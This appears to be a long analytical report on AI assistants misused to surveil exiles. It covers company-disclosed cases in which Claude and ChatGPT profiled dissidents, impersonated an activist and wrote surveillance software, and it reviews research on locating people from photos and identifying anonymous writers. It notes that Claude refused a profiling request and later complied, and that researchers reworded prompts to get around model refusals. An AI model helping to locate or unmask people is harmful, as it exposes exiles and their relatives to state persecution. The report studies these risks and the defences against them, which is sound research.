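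The other unit was building tools that could take that next step, including one to unmask users of a messaging service, one to match phone numbers to identities, and a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times utility while it collected identities from social networks. The unit used these tools mainly on people in Iran. Both units entered information into a central case-management system. Each person's file held their national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab labelled "action". A diaspora account in such a system could lead officers to the owner's relatives in Iran as well as to the owner abroad.

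Another actor linked to Iran used Claude to build and run a tool that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. The actor already had a list of targets, and the tool added information about them from open sources. Most members of Jewish organisations abroad have no tie to the Iranian state, so the case falls outside the usual definition of transnational repression. But the danger to them is similar, and an assistant that watched only for governments pursuing their own nationals would miss it.

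### A surveillance vendor and an exile group

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial surveillance platform. Anthropic believes the account was working for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leanings and demographic group, with a confidence rating for every finding. One of the six demographic groups was "diaspora", and the platform sorted people abroad into supporters and opponents of their government. Its briefings were in formal Arabic and resembled government reports, which suggests customers in the Gulf.

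The user had also prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a company brochure that offered to infiltrate private chat groups with fake accounts and copy their membership lists. Anthropic caught the user's operation at the pilot stage and found no evidence that it had reached real targets in this way.

In the cases so far, the people searching worked for a state or hoped to sell to one. The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), by contrast, is an exiled opposition group. Users whom Anthropic linked to the MEK collected material from more than 500 social media channels and profiled people living inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. They also had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate the activist's style, and hold live political conversations with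 the activist's contacts. They then used an archive of 51,944 messages to compile psychological dossiers on dozens of people. At least four of the users worked for the group's official media, though Anthropic could not establish how much of the activity the group's leadership controlled.

The purpose seems to have been persuasion and recruitment. Even so, a file recording that a named person in Shiraz has an arrest record and talks to the opposition would be very dangerous for that person if Iranian security officers obtained it. Exiles can therefore put others at risk by making the same requests that governments make. Proof that a user is an Iranian dissident would not show that the request is safe.

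### What the models refused

The companies do not consistently mention refusals. If their account of a case does not include one, the model may never have refused, or it may have refused without anyone recording it.

| Case | What the model refused | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal on Uyghur travel (OpenAI) | Nothing mentioned | Unclear whether it drafted the text |
| Funders of an X account, organisers of a petition (OpenAI) | Nothing mentioned | Returned public information that did not answer the question |
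| "Cyber special operations" (OpenAI) | Planning a smear campaign against a Japanese politician | Edited status reports |
| Li Ying (OpenAI) | Insulting comments | Unclear how it answered the request for public information |
| System to monitor "key persons" (OpenAI) | No outright refusal, but no advice on collecting data | Advised on storing and managing data |
| Uyghurs in Syria (Anthropic) | Covert interrogation, large numbers of fake personas | Profiled people, located places, wrote recruitment messages |
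| Religious figures (Anthropic) | Nothing mentioned | Compiled dossiers |
| Dissidents and events abroad (Anthropic) | Nothing mentioned | Profiled activists, wrote daily briefings |
| Ten private citizens inside China (Anthropic) | The initial request | Later produced guidance naming all ten |
| Iranian units (Anthropic) | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Wrote much of the surveillance software |
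| Israelis and the Jewish diaspora (Anthropic) | Nothing mentioned | Ran a profiling tool |
| S2T platform (Anthropic) | Nothing mentioned | Sorted people by location and politics |
| MEK (Anthropic) | Nothing mentioned | Profiled people, impersonated an activist |

Most of the refusals concern requests that sound hostile, such as those for smears, insults, interrogation and propaganda. The models usually complied with requests to summarise, translate, sort and code, the tasks that help most in finding and watching people. None of these cases clearly shows a model refusing to say where somebody was. Such refusals may still be common, since a company may never investigate a user who asks for a home address, gets nothing and gives up.

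Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". A police academy student had picked out the ten private citizens for "control", the Chinese security services' term for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. Claude refused at first but later complied. In another of the three linked Chinese cases, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

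The only refusal rate in these reports comes from the case of an Iranian actor who was building malware to use on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten requests that were openly malicious, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent with the rest of the work. That rate is encouraging, but most people who compile a dossier on a priest don't need to ask for anything that looks malicious.

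OpenAI has the same difficulty. It places a substantial share of hostile use in a "gray zone" of translations, code changes and similar requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. It therefore looks for patterns in a user's behaviour rather than judging single exchanges. Pundyk and colleagues give similar advice, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a digest of their commentary. They advise companies to look for combinations of social media monitoring, geolocation, profiling of weaknesses and inference of political views, since each is common on its own.

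### How much the assistants added

The strongest evidence that AI made these operations more capable is the amount of work one person did. That person ran four lines of work on religious communities at once, each producing dossiers or digests from sources in several languages. Anthropic says this unit once needed many teams of analysts, but does not explain how it knows this. Still, nobody would expect a single analyst to produce so much unaided, and the daily briefings of the other Chinese operations also suggest that AI saved labour.

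The Syrian case shows most clearly how an assistant can replace language skills. Without an assistant, a user who knew no Arabic would have had to hire a speaker of the dialect whom the security services could trust, and such people are presumably scarce. Claude also replied fast enough to keep a conversation going. Anthropic suspects that the user passed the findings to a case officer, but does not say whether anyone agreed to inform, so it is hard to judge how convincing the messages were.

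There is much less evidence that assistants found anything a competent analyst could not have. ChatGPT failed to name the funders or the petition organisers. The Iranian tool for profiling Jewish organisations worked from an existing list, and the material on Uyghurs in Syria came from chats that the user had already extracted by other means. In its 2025 hacking cases, OpenAI likewise saw faster work but no new offensive capabilities. These findings may not hold for long, because Anthropic's surveillance cases all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos models.

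Anthropic's Jacob Klein holds that AI has made surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target. He is right about communities, but less clearly right about individuals. The targets in nearly every case were Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong followers, Hong Kong democrats or opponents of the Iranian government, whom these states pursued long before chatbots existed. But no officer would have read 155,216 tweets to pick out 39 accounts, and some of the account owners may never have interested the Iranian state before. When compiling a file takes almost no work, even a college instructor becomes worth one, so many more members of the same groups can come under surveillance.

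The S2T case also raises the possibility that AI will increase the number of governments able to target exiles, without changing whom any of them wants to target. China and Iran already have large security services, so an assistant saves them money, but a government without analysts or engineers could buy a finished platform and begin watching its diaspora for the first time.

### After a refusal or a ban

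In mid-October 2025 the user who reported on "cyber special operations" asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead despite the refusal. OpenAI then found one of the campaign's hashtags on X and other sites, along with memes that its models did not appear to have made. The campaign attracted almost no attention, and the most viewed meme that OpenAI found on one Japanese site had 108 views. The refusal probably had little to do with this, since the user reported that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

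The user's reports also described AI models running on the teams' own machines. Most were Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. One monthly report claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not verify this. The hackers who wrote to groups critical of the Communist Party had also asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek.

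Anthropic's Klein told Axios that some actors had also switched to open-source models once Claude's safeguards or account bans caused them too much trouble. Anthropic's ban did not stop Mali's surveillance platform, which already ran on local models.

Users also move from one commercial assistant to another. OpenAI found that an influence operation Anthropic banned in 2025 was connected to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. In 2026 a tip from OpenAI about a returning offender led Anthropic to an operation in Kenya that was mass-producing political posts. Neither operation was looking for exiles, but a surveillance unit could switch assistants in the same way, and without such tips each company would have to detect it independently.

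Refusing may still hinder these operators. Chinese operators have free access to capable Chinese models, yet some took the trouble to reach ChatGPT and Claude from a country where neither is offered. OpenAI says it cannot determine why. Presumably the American models did some jobs better or more conveniently, in which case losing them makes the operators' work harder. The effect will be greatest for a contractor or an informant's handler who has no machine able to run a large model and no colleague to set one up.

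The effect of a refusal or ban also depends on its timing. Anthropic banned the S2T account before it found any sign of use against real people, but the Malian platform no longer depended on Claude. A refusal during the design of a surveillance system can delay the whole system. Once the system runs without the assistant, a ban only stops its developers from using the assistant to improve it.

When an officer moves to a model on a local server, no outside company can see the requests, ban the account or warn anybody. A company might therefore be tempted to let a suspicious user continue for a while to learn more, as police sometimes do. That would mean helping the user act against real people to get information, and none of these reports suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic has deliberately done so.

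### What the companies cannot see

Each company sees misuse only on its own platform. OpenAI describes its 2025 cases as "a limited snapshot", and Pundyk and colleagues suspect that Google DeepMind and xAI encounter similar operations. They add that without a common reporting standard, outsiders have nothing to assess.

Reports published since September 2026 have concentrated on other kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers a Russian and an Iranian influence operation that hid behind invented journalists and a think tank. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November after a September edition, examines hostile use of its Gemini models and of other companies' tools. Google's shorter *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the November findings as a shift towards cyberattacks that run by themselves.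 In July 2026, Microsoft's investigators described a way of stealing data from hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. Anthropic says a Russian espionage group used this method, with Claude's help, to target people connected with Ukraine. The stolen guest records could have shown who was staying where, although the group seems to have been spying on officials and drone makers rather than pursuing exiles.

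The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. Readers can't calculate a rate of misuse from them without knowing how many accounts the company examined, cleared and missed. OpenAI presents its cases as part of an argument for "democratic AI" and American leadership, and both companies benefit from being seen to catch offenders. This makes their admissions of failure more persuasive. Anthropic had no commercial motive to reveal that Claude compiled dossiers on clergy for Chinese officials.

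The reports also cover few countries. OpenAI's surveillance cases concern China, and Anthropic's concern China, Iran, Mali and a vendor probably selling to Gulf states. Turkey and Russia rank second and third in Freedom House's count of physical incidents, yet neither appears as the government behind a surveillance case. Their agencies may prefer other models or may be harder to notice. Using Claude from China or Iran already breaks Anthropic's rules on where the service is available, so an account there may attract attention that a Turkish police officer's account would not.

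Anthropic gives a confidence level for many of its attributions. It has high confidence that the two Iranian units belonged to paramilitary and domestic security bodies, and medium confidence that a contractor ran the news-scoring operation. It has low confidence that the user in the Syrian case was a contractor for Chinese state security, rather than an officer. Much of the evidence came from the users, who named their employers, pasted in official templates or used the security services' vocabulary. More careful users would reveal less, and their requests might look like a journalist's or a doctoral student's.

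Users' claims of success also call for caution, because officials writing to superiors have reason to exaggerate. The reports on "cyber special operations" do include some unflattering figures, however. In one, the user recorded that fewer than 150 of the more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI also used outside evidence to confirm some effects. The user claimed that false complaints had led X to restrict the account of the dissident Hui Bo. The account was restricted in November 2025, although OpenAI could not show that the complaints were the cause.

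The companies know least about the people these users were looking for. Anthropic banned the users and says it shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It does not say whether anyone warned the owners of the 39 accounts, the organisers in Vancouver or the instructor. Google and Apple notify their users when a state tries to hack them, but someone profiled with Claude may never have used it, and Anthropic may have no way to contact them. Pundyk and colleagues therefore recommend warning whole communities, in languages and formats their members can understand. They also want companies to preserve evidence, which might one day allow a court to connect a conversation with an attack. As of 8 November, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* had found no public reply from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind or xAI.

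Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how often its model was right when it gave banned users a location or identity. A correct answer can expose someone who had good reason to feel safe, but a wrong one can also do harm by sending officers to a stranger's door or the wrong family. Anthropic has begun separate tests of how well its models find people from fragments of information.

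## Experiments on locating people from photographs

Outside researchers have tested how well vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can identify where a photograph was taken. They used photographs whose locations they already knew. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, so anyone who can upload a picture can ask where it was taken.

### How a model places a photo

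A phone usually stores a photo's coordinates in the image file, but many social media platforms remove them when somebody posts the photo. A model then has only the picture to work from. One part of the model turns the picture into numbers, which the language model processes together with the question. Training on huge numbers of pictures and texts has linked details such as roof tiles, road markings and alphabets with the places where they occur. Few places match all the details in a picture, even though each detail may fit dozens of countries.

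Skilled players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a street image was taken, work in a similar way. Casapu, a world champion, told Georgia Tech that roads and electricity poles usually reveal the country, and that vegetation, landscape and architecture then narrow down the location.

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, identified 102 kinds of clue that three models mentioned when they found the right metropolitan area. The most common included building styles, plants, the quality of the light, licence plates, street signs and rubbish bins. Some decisive clues are tiny. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a picture that can be placed in Cambodia from a floor sign in Khmer script. Someone checking a photo before posting it would probably look for faces and house numbers and miss a sign like that.

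Some models can also zoom in on part of a picture or search the web. *GEO-Detective* (2026) describes an agent that chooses its strategy based on how difficult the picture is, and can run a reverse image search to look for similar pictures online.

### How researchers score the guesses

Researchers measure accuracy by the distance between the guessed and true locations. They usually report the share of guesses within 1 km (roughly a street), 25 km (a city) and 200 km (a region). Many also report the median error.

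A model's median error can be misleading if the model often declines to answer. In tests by Luo and colleagues, GPT-4o had the lowest median error of any model, at 400 metres, but it gave a usable answer for only 13% of the photos. Across all the photos, it placed 6% within 564 metres, the same share as untrained people.

Luo and colleagues therefore devised a score that combines accuracy with the answer rate. They multiply the median error, the mean error and π to get an area, count how many times the Earth's land surface must be halved to reach that area, and weight the result by how often the model answers. The area is about 16,400 square kilometres for the human participants. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest score with a single guess, it is 76 times smaller, at about 215 square kilometres, which is still the area of a fair-sized city.

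### Photos of homes in California

These figures come from DoxBench, a set of 500 photos that the researchers took with iPhones in and around six Californian cities. They posed for more than 100 scenes, including selfies, to imitate what people post. The photos show recognisable people in public places, homes with nobody in view, and homes with a recognisable person. Thirteen models tried to locate the photos, as did 268 people with less than six months' experience of geolocation, whom the researchers recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Besides the median, the main measure was the share of photos placed within 564 metres, the distance at which California law treats a location as precise and therefore sensitive.

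Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 20% of the photos that closely, GPT-5 placed 17%, and the human participants placed 6%. GPT-5's median error was 4.4 km, compared with 37 km for the participants. When the researchers let GPT-5 name three places, one of them was close enough for 22% of the photos.

The models were on average 11 percentage points less accurate at locating empty homes than public scenes, and accuracy fell another 3 points when a person was in view. This is somewhat reassuring for people in hiding, who usually most need to conceal where they live. But even a model that finds only one home in ten does so in minutes, for a requester who may know nothing about geolocation.

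The human participants are a weak stand-in for a determined searcher, because someone obsessed with a single target will study a picture far longer than a person earning a small fee. In 2019 a stalker worked out where the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka lived from a reflection in her eyes in a selfie, and assaulted her. When Luo and colleagues imitated the case with reflections in glass and car bodies, the models placed only 3.5% of the pictures within 564 metres. The stalker's success is a single case and doesn't show how often people manage this.

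Earlier studies with other photos also found useful but unreliable performance. *Mission* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes ETHAN, a system that has a model reason step by step. It placed 28.7% of images within 1 km of their true location and won 85.4% of its GeoGuessr games. The win rate is less alarming than it sounds, because a player wins by guessing closer than the opponent, even if both are far off. The researchers stress that ordinary models often had low accuracy in absolute terms.

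*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models on four sets of images. The models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts. People tend to photograph things that stand out, such as a view or a shopfront, whereas a camera on a mapping car also records featureless road. The photos that exiles post may therefore be easier to locate than the street images used in many tests.

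The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded a project by the same universities and the campaign group Privacy International. One result is Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026), which lists surveillance by authoritarian governments among the immediate and long-term risks. It also warns that most people do not know that widely available tools can work out where a photo was taken even after its coordinates have been removed.

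### Bellingcat's holiday pictures

Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, has tested chatbots since 2023 to see whether they could help with its work. In the first results, reported in *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?*, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard failed to find the exact spot in easy pictures even after the tester named the city. Bing placed Edmonton's city hall at a bridge that was not in the photo. For a picture from Ottawa, it invented the camera model and exposure settings.

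Two years later, in June 2025, Bellingcat ran 500 tests with 25 of its staff's own holiday photos, taken on every continent. The best models, led by OpenAI's o4-mini-high, beat Google Lens, a standard tool investigators use to find similar images, but Lens beat most of the models.

Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, from that August, repeated the trial without five photos that had since appeared in an article. The testers scored each answer from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for an accurate and specific place. Google's AI Mode, which combines a Gemini model with web search, did best and was the only system to recognise a hotel and Ferris wheel behind the dunes at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Most older models had named the right country but the wrong town. Two versions of GPT-5 chose a beach in France.

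Twenty photos are too few to rank models with similar scores, and the scores cannot be converted into kilometres. But the photos are probably not in any model's training data, which is an advantage over tests built from public collections. The trial also shows that a newer model may be worse at this task. GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had by then withdrawn. Even the best systems sometimes confidently named the wrong place.

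### Newer models

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison of several leading models. The researchers used DoxBench photos of homes with a person in view, and street images from 88 countries. On a small subset of the home photos, GPT-5 placed 20% within 1 km of the true location and 57% within 25 km, with almost the same results on the fuller set. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 often refused such requests, so the researchers worded them to get around the refusals. The figures therefore show what the models can do, and an ordinary user might get less help.

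Wu and colleagues tested other photos, from 108 countries, and separated pictures dominated by a world-famous landmark from the rest.

| Photos | Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian homes with a person in view (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 19% | 59% |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19% | 57% |
| The same | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18% | 61% |
| Streets in 88 countries (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 5% | 20% |
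| The same | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 21% |
| Mixed photos without a famous landmark (Wu and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 55% |
| Mixed photos with a famous landmark (Wu and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 82% |

Accuracy in these experiments depended far more on the photos than on the model. GPT-5's median error was about 6 km for the Californian homes and 178 km for the streets of 88 countries. A single accuracy figure for "AI geolocation" is therefore nearly meaningless without a description of the photos.

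All the models in the table have successors. On photos without famous landmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right city 51% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4 scored 40%, lower than OpenAI's older o3 at 47%. Jin, Li and Sun (2026) report in *VeilLens* that a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 40% of their test images within 500 metres, by far the highest share at that distance in any of these studies. One of their examples is a medieval gate in Bonn. If many of the images show well-photographed European streets, the figure will overstate the danger elsewhere.

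The most recent measurements are from November 2026 and used pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24% of them within 1 km of where they were taken, and GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17%. These shares look similar to GPT-5's, but the pictures are different, so we can't tell from them whether models have improved since. Nobody appears to have run the newest models on DoxBench with the original scoring. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because DoxBench has been public since 2025 and a recent model may have been trained on it.

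### Recognising the photographer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported the November measurements in *Where or Who?*, and also found a flaw in the tests. Specialised geolocation systems learn from a large collection of photos with known locations or look up similar pictures in it. In four of the five standard tests that Jiang and colleagues examined, between 56% and 98% of the test photos came from people who also had photos in that collection. One person's photos often share a camera, a style and a region, so a system could get the answer right by matching the photographer without recognising the place.

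To measure the effect of this overlap, the researchers removed it and retrained or re-ran the systems. They also tried removing the same number of photos at random, to check whether having less data was enough to lower the scores. The random removal changed the share of correctly named countries by at most 1.2 percentage points. Removing the overlap in photographers lowered it by 27 to 39 points for the three systems they compared most closely. One of these, PLONK, fell from 73% to 47%.

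The rankings changed as well. PLONK dropped from first to fourth on the street-image test, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, which do not use the collection, moved up to first and second. These two models also took the top two places on the Flickr test. When a photographer's work is not in the specialised software's data, a general assistant that anyone can use is better at locating the photographs, although the older rankings had made the specialised software look like the main threat to privacy.

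One weakness of this conclusion is that the assistants, too, may have been trained on some of the Flickr test photos. The photos have been online for years, and Google and OpenAI do not publish their training data. This problem is less likely to affect Bellingcat's trials, or results from DoxBench when it was new.

Matching a photo to the same photographer's earlier pictures is an error in a test, but for some exiles it would also be a danger. If a woman posted holiday pictures with their locations for years before she fled, and a specialised system has them in its database, her later pictures may be easier to place. Jiang and colleagues found some support for this. One specialised system beat Gemini 3.8 Flash by 6 percentage points on photos whose photographers were in its database and trailed it by 9 on the rest. But the advantage is greatest when someone photographs the same places again,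 and people who have moved to another country mostly do not do so.

Accuracy also varies by region. *X Marks the Spot* (2026), which presents another specialised system, warns that errors may be larger in regions with little training data. DoxBench covers one of the most photographed parts of the world, not South-East Asia or East Africa, where most of the recent physical incidents took place. A refugee in Nairobi is probably harder to locate than a student in San Diego, though a distinctive script or a shop sign can offset that difference.

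### When a city is enough

A circle with a radius of 25 km covers nearly 2,000 square kilometres, enough to contain a large city, while one with a radius of 1 km covers about 3 square kilometres. In a district with 10,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, some 31,000 people live inside the smaller circle, so even a guess that counts as a success in these studies does not give an attacker an address. In a village, the same circle may contain every house, but far fewer people.

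The danger of a city-level answer depends on what the searcher can do with it. If twenty families from a persecuted minority live in a provincial town, an informant at the only prayer house or grocery that serves them could find a newcomer within days. The same person would be much harder to find in London. A city may also be enough if the searcher already knows something else, such as the name of an employer with only one office there.

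Sometimes knowing the nearest city is of little use to a pursuer. The Fox Hunt agents in New Jersey, for example, needed to find a house. In other cases, the country alone is enough for an arrest or deportation, and the models are much better at identifying that. GPT-5 placed 80% of the street images within 750 km of their true location, which roughly corresponds to the right country.

The tests score one photo at a time, but an exile may have posted hundreds. Even if most show nothing useful, one with a legible sign can be enough to locate them. A 20% success rate on single photos therefore understates the risk to someone who posts often, though nobody has measured by how much.

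In about two in five of the DoxBench attempts in the table, the model gave no answer or was off by more than 25 km. Wrong answers do not reliably protect people, though, because a state security service can send somebody to check a doubtful guess.

### From a photo to a home

A correct answer gives the camera's location at one moment, but it does not show that the person lives there or took the picture. The photo may be from a holiday or an earlier stage of the escape, or it may be a friend's. DoxBench makes the connection between where a photo was taken and where the person lives look stronger than it is, because the researchers deliberately photographed homes. Luo and colleagues do distinguish between the temporary risk when a photo shows someone in a public place and the lasting risk when it shows a household.

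Models are also worse at dating a photo than at locating it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports an experiment in which models were best at naming the location, less accurate on the date and worst at naming the photographer. A mistake about the location often led to mistakes about the other two, because later reasoning built on it. A searcher who identifies a balcony in Tbilisi from a photo may therefore not know whether the family moved away two years ago.

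Some kinds of picture are more likely to show where a person lives. Photographs of the view from the same window in January, May and October suggest a home, as does one of a child's birthday party in a kitchen. Locating a single image is then only part of the search, which also depends on captions, dates and other posts.

### Changing a photo before posting it

People can reduce the risk by altering their own pictures. Cropping out a sign helps if the sign was the main clue. But Luo and colleagues found that blurring the obvious clues offered limited protection, since models could use the remaining ones. Adding random noise worked only when it was strong enough to spoil the picture.

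Researchers have developed two approaches that are more sophisticated. One confuses a model by slightly changing pixels across the image, which people should barely notice. GeoShield, a 2026 method of this kind, concentrates on the parts that reveal the location. The other approach edits the clues to the location, for instance by replacing a shop sign with one from a neighbouring country.

GeoCloak combines the two. It finds the clues, edits them and checks whether its own model can still locate the picture. It repeats this up to 20 times. Across five leading models and a smaller specialised one, GeoCloak lowered the share of correctly named cities from 41% to 10%, while GeoShield lowered it to 20%. In a small study, people rated the picture quality 4.4 out of 5 for GeoCloak and 2.5 for GeoShield. The test left out photos of famous landmarks, on the assumption that people who post them want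 others to know where they are.

Wang and colleagues use a diffusion model, the type of AI that generates images, to make subtler changes than GeoShield does. After these changes, fewer than 5% of guesses on the DoxBench home photos fell within 1 km. GeoShield had barely reduced that share for Claude Opus 4.5, from 19% to 17%. But between 18% and 46% of guesses still fell within 25 km, depending on the model, and GPT-5 placed 95% within 750 km. The method may hide a street, but it would not help someone who needs to hide which country they are in. A stronger version, which repaints houses and plants, reduced correct guesses of the country to between 50% and 85% on a small subset, still too many for anyone to rely on the method.

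VeilLens lets users choose how precise a location they are willing to reveal and which clues to remove. It cut the share of images located to within 500 metres from 40% to 15%. Simply asking an OpenAI image generator to edit the pictures reduced it to 17%, so much of the benefit may come from editing itself. Of the 25 people in the user study, 13 said they would use VeilLens for everyday sharing.

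At its strictest setting, GeoCloak takes a median of 8.3 minutes and $0.32 per photo, which is manageable for one picture but less so for an archive, since 200 photos would take about 28 hours and $64. The user must also enter each photo's true location, so if GeoCloak runs on an outside company's models, a person in hiding has to send that company both the picture and the location. Wu and colleagues offer a version that runs entirely on the user's own machines, which would suit a refugee organisation with technical staff better than a family with one phone.

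Edits of this kind can also make a photo less useful as evidence. An exile who photographs a protest outside an embassy may want reporters to confirm the location, and invented signs would mislead them.

None of these methods protects photos that are already online. They alter a photo before the user posts it, and their designers assume that the searcher has only the altered copy. Older posts keep every clue, and even if the owner replaces or deletes one, the original may survive in a screenshot, a web archive or a police file. The methods also work only if the person posting the photo uses them, so an exile who edits every picture can still appear in a cousin's unedited wedding album. Anyone who fled after years of ordinary posting has to rely on the searcher not finding those pictures, or on the assistant not working out where they were taken.

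## Experiments on identifying people from text and web searches

A search for an exile often starts with an anonymous account. Researchers have measured how often language models can identify a person from an account's posts, a single unsigned text, or an interview with the names removed. In most of these experiments, they used people whose identities they already knew so that they could check the answers.

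### How harmless details single somebody out

Suppose an anonymous account belongs to a nurse who moved to a city of 400,000 people two years ago and has a brother in prison abroad. If one resident in 50 is a nurse, the city has 8,000 nurses. If one in 40 of those arrived in the right year, 200 remain, and if one in 500 of those has a brother in a foreign prison, the expected number is 0.4. Anyone who fits all three details is probably the writer. These fractions are illustrative, and the details are not independent, since people who have just fled a country are more likely to have relatives in its prisons. Even if the expected number were ten times higher, it would be only four.

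Researchers could identify people from seemingly anonymous data long before chatbots. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth are enough to single out 87% of Americans. A few years later, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix with public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method needed data in tables, but people mostly reveal themselves in prose, which somebody had to read. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that the cost of analysts has protected people more than secrecy has.

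Language models reduce the effort needed to identify someone. A model can pick out identifying details from years of posts, and an agent can then search the web for people who match them. A skilled investigator would use the same method but would not repeat it for thousands of accounts.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* repeated the Netflix test with general-purpose models. For each of 1,000 users, the researchers took a few film ratings, changed about half of the scores by one star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. The model had to find the same user among all 1,000. With two ratings, GPT-5 chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the purpose-built algorithm and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, every method scored at least 97%.

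The researchers also gave a Gemini agent 40 of the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. The agent named ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The researchers had picked histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so ten out of 40 is not a typical rate. Naming the person behind a history also reveals any searches they made about illness, debt or family trouble.

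### Matching accounts to names

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* tested an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their LinkedIn profiles there. With the names and links removed, the agent correctly identified 226 of them, so its recall (the share of people it found) was 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, so its precision (the share of its answers that were right) was 90%. It gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52%, and precision was between 72% and 90%.

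A second experiment instead started with a known person and looked for their anonymous account, as a government that already suspects a particular critic might want to do. The researchers compared 987 LinkedIn profiles with about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When the system was tuned so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45% of the accounts, while an adapted version of the Netflix algorithm found 0.1%.

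Searching a larger pool of accounts made people only somewhat harder to identify. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% to 55% when the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000, and the researchers estimate by extrapolation that it would be about 45% with a million. Posting less protected people much more. In a test that matched Reddit users across film communities, the system found 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

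Opening a new account may not break the link to an old one. The researchers split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users in two, removed a year of comments between the halves, and had the system match the halves among 10,000 candidates. It matched about a third of them at 99% precision. An exile who abandons an account on leaving and starts another a year later could be recognisable in the same way if their interests and turns of phrase stay the same.

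The researchers acknowledge that these recall figures probably overstate the danger to careful users, because people who publicly link their accounts are not hiding. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to be similar for other accounts, but that seems less certain for exiles who deliberately post false details about where they live or what they do.

### Interviews with the names removed

Human rights groups and newspapers often publish testimony from people whose names they withhold. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) tested how well withholding names protects these people. They generated 822 interviews about using AI at work, each based on public facts about a real person who had answered questions under their own name on Reddit, and then removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones.

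Wen and Li told models to identify each interviewee, testing 15 combinations of model, search settings and reasoning settings. The best five combinations each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees. Two of the five used open-weight models.

Most failures happened because the search never turned up the right person. When the person's name appeared in a search result, the models identified them 91% of the time, but the name appeared for at most 53% of the interviews. Staying out of search results therefore protects people, but not completely, because three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees without searching, from what they had learned in training.

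The models could name several candidates in one answer, and their stated confidence helped separate the correct ones from the wrong ones. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all candidates were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked as high or very high confidence. A requester could therefore discard most of the wrong candidates without checking any of them. Averaged over the configurations, the models confidently identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, probably because a professor's publications and employer are easy to look up. An exiled historian with a university web page is likely to be much easier to name than a cook without one.

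Of 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic published with direct identifiers removed, Wen and Li found only 43 (3.4%) for which repeated searches kept leading to the same person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* reports 9 apparent successes among 33 scientists in the same collection who had discussed their past research. Part of the gap between 3.4% and the 48% for generated interviews comes from Wen and Li's strict checks and the smaller model they used for the real interviews. They had also based the generated interviews on people with a public presence online, which many of the real interviewees may lack. The 48% figure is therefore a better guide for a well-known activist, and the 3.4% figure is better for someone who has left few public traces.

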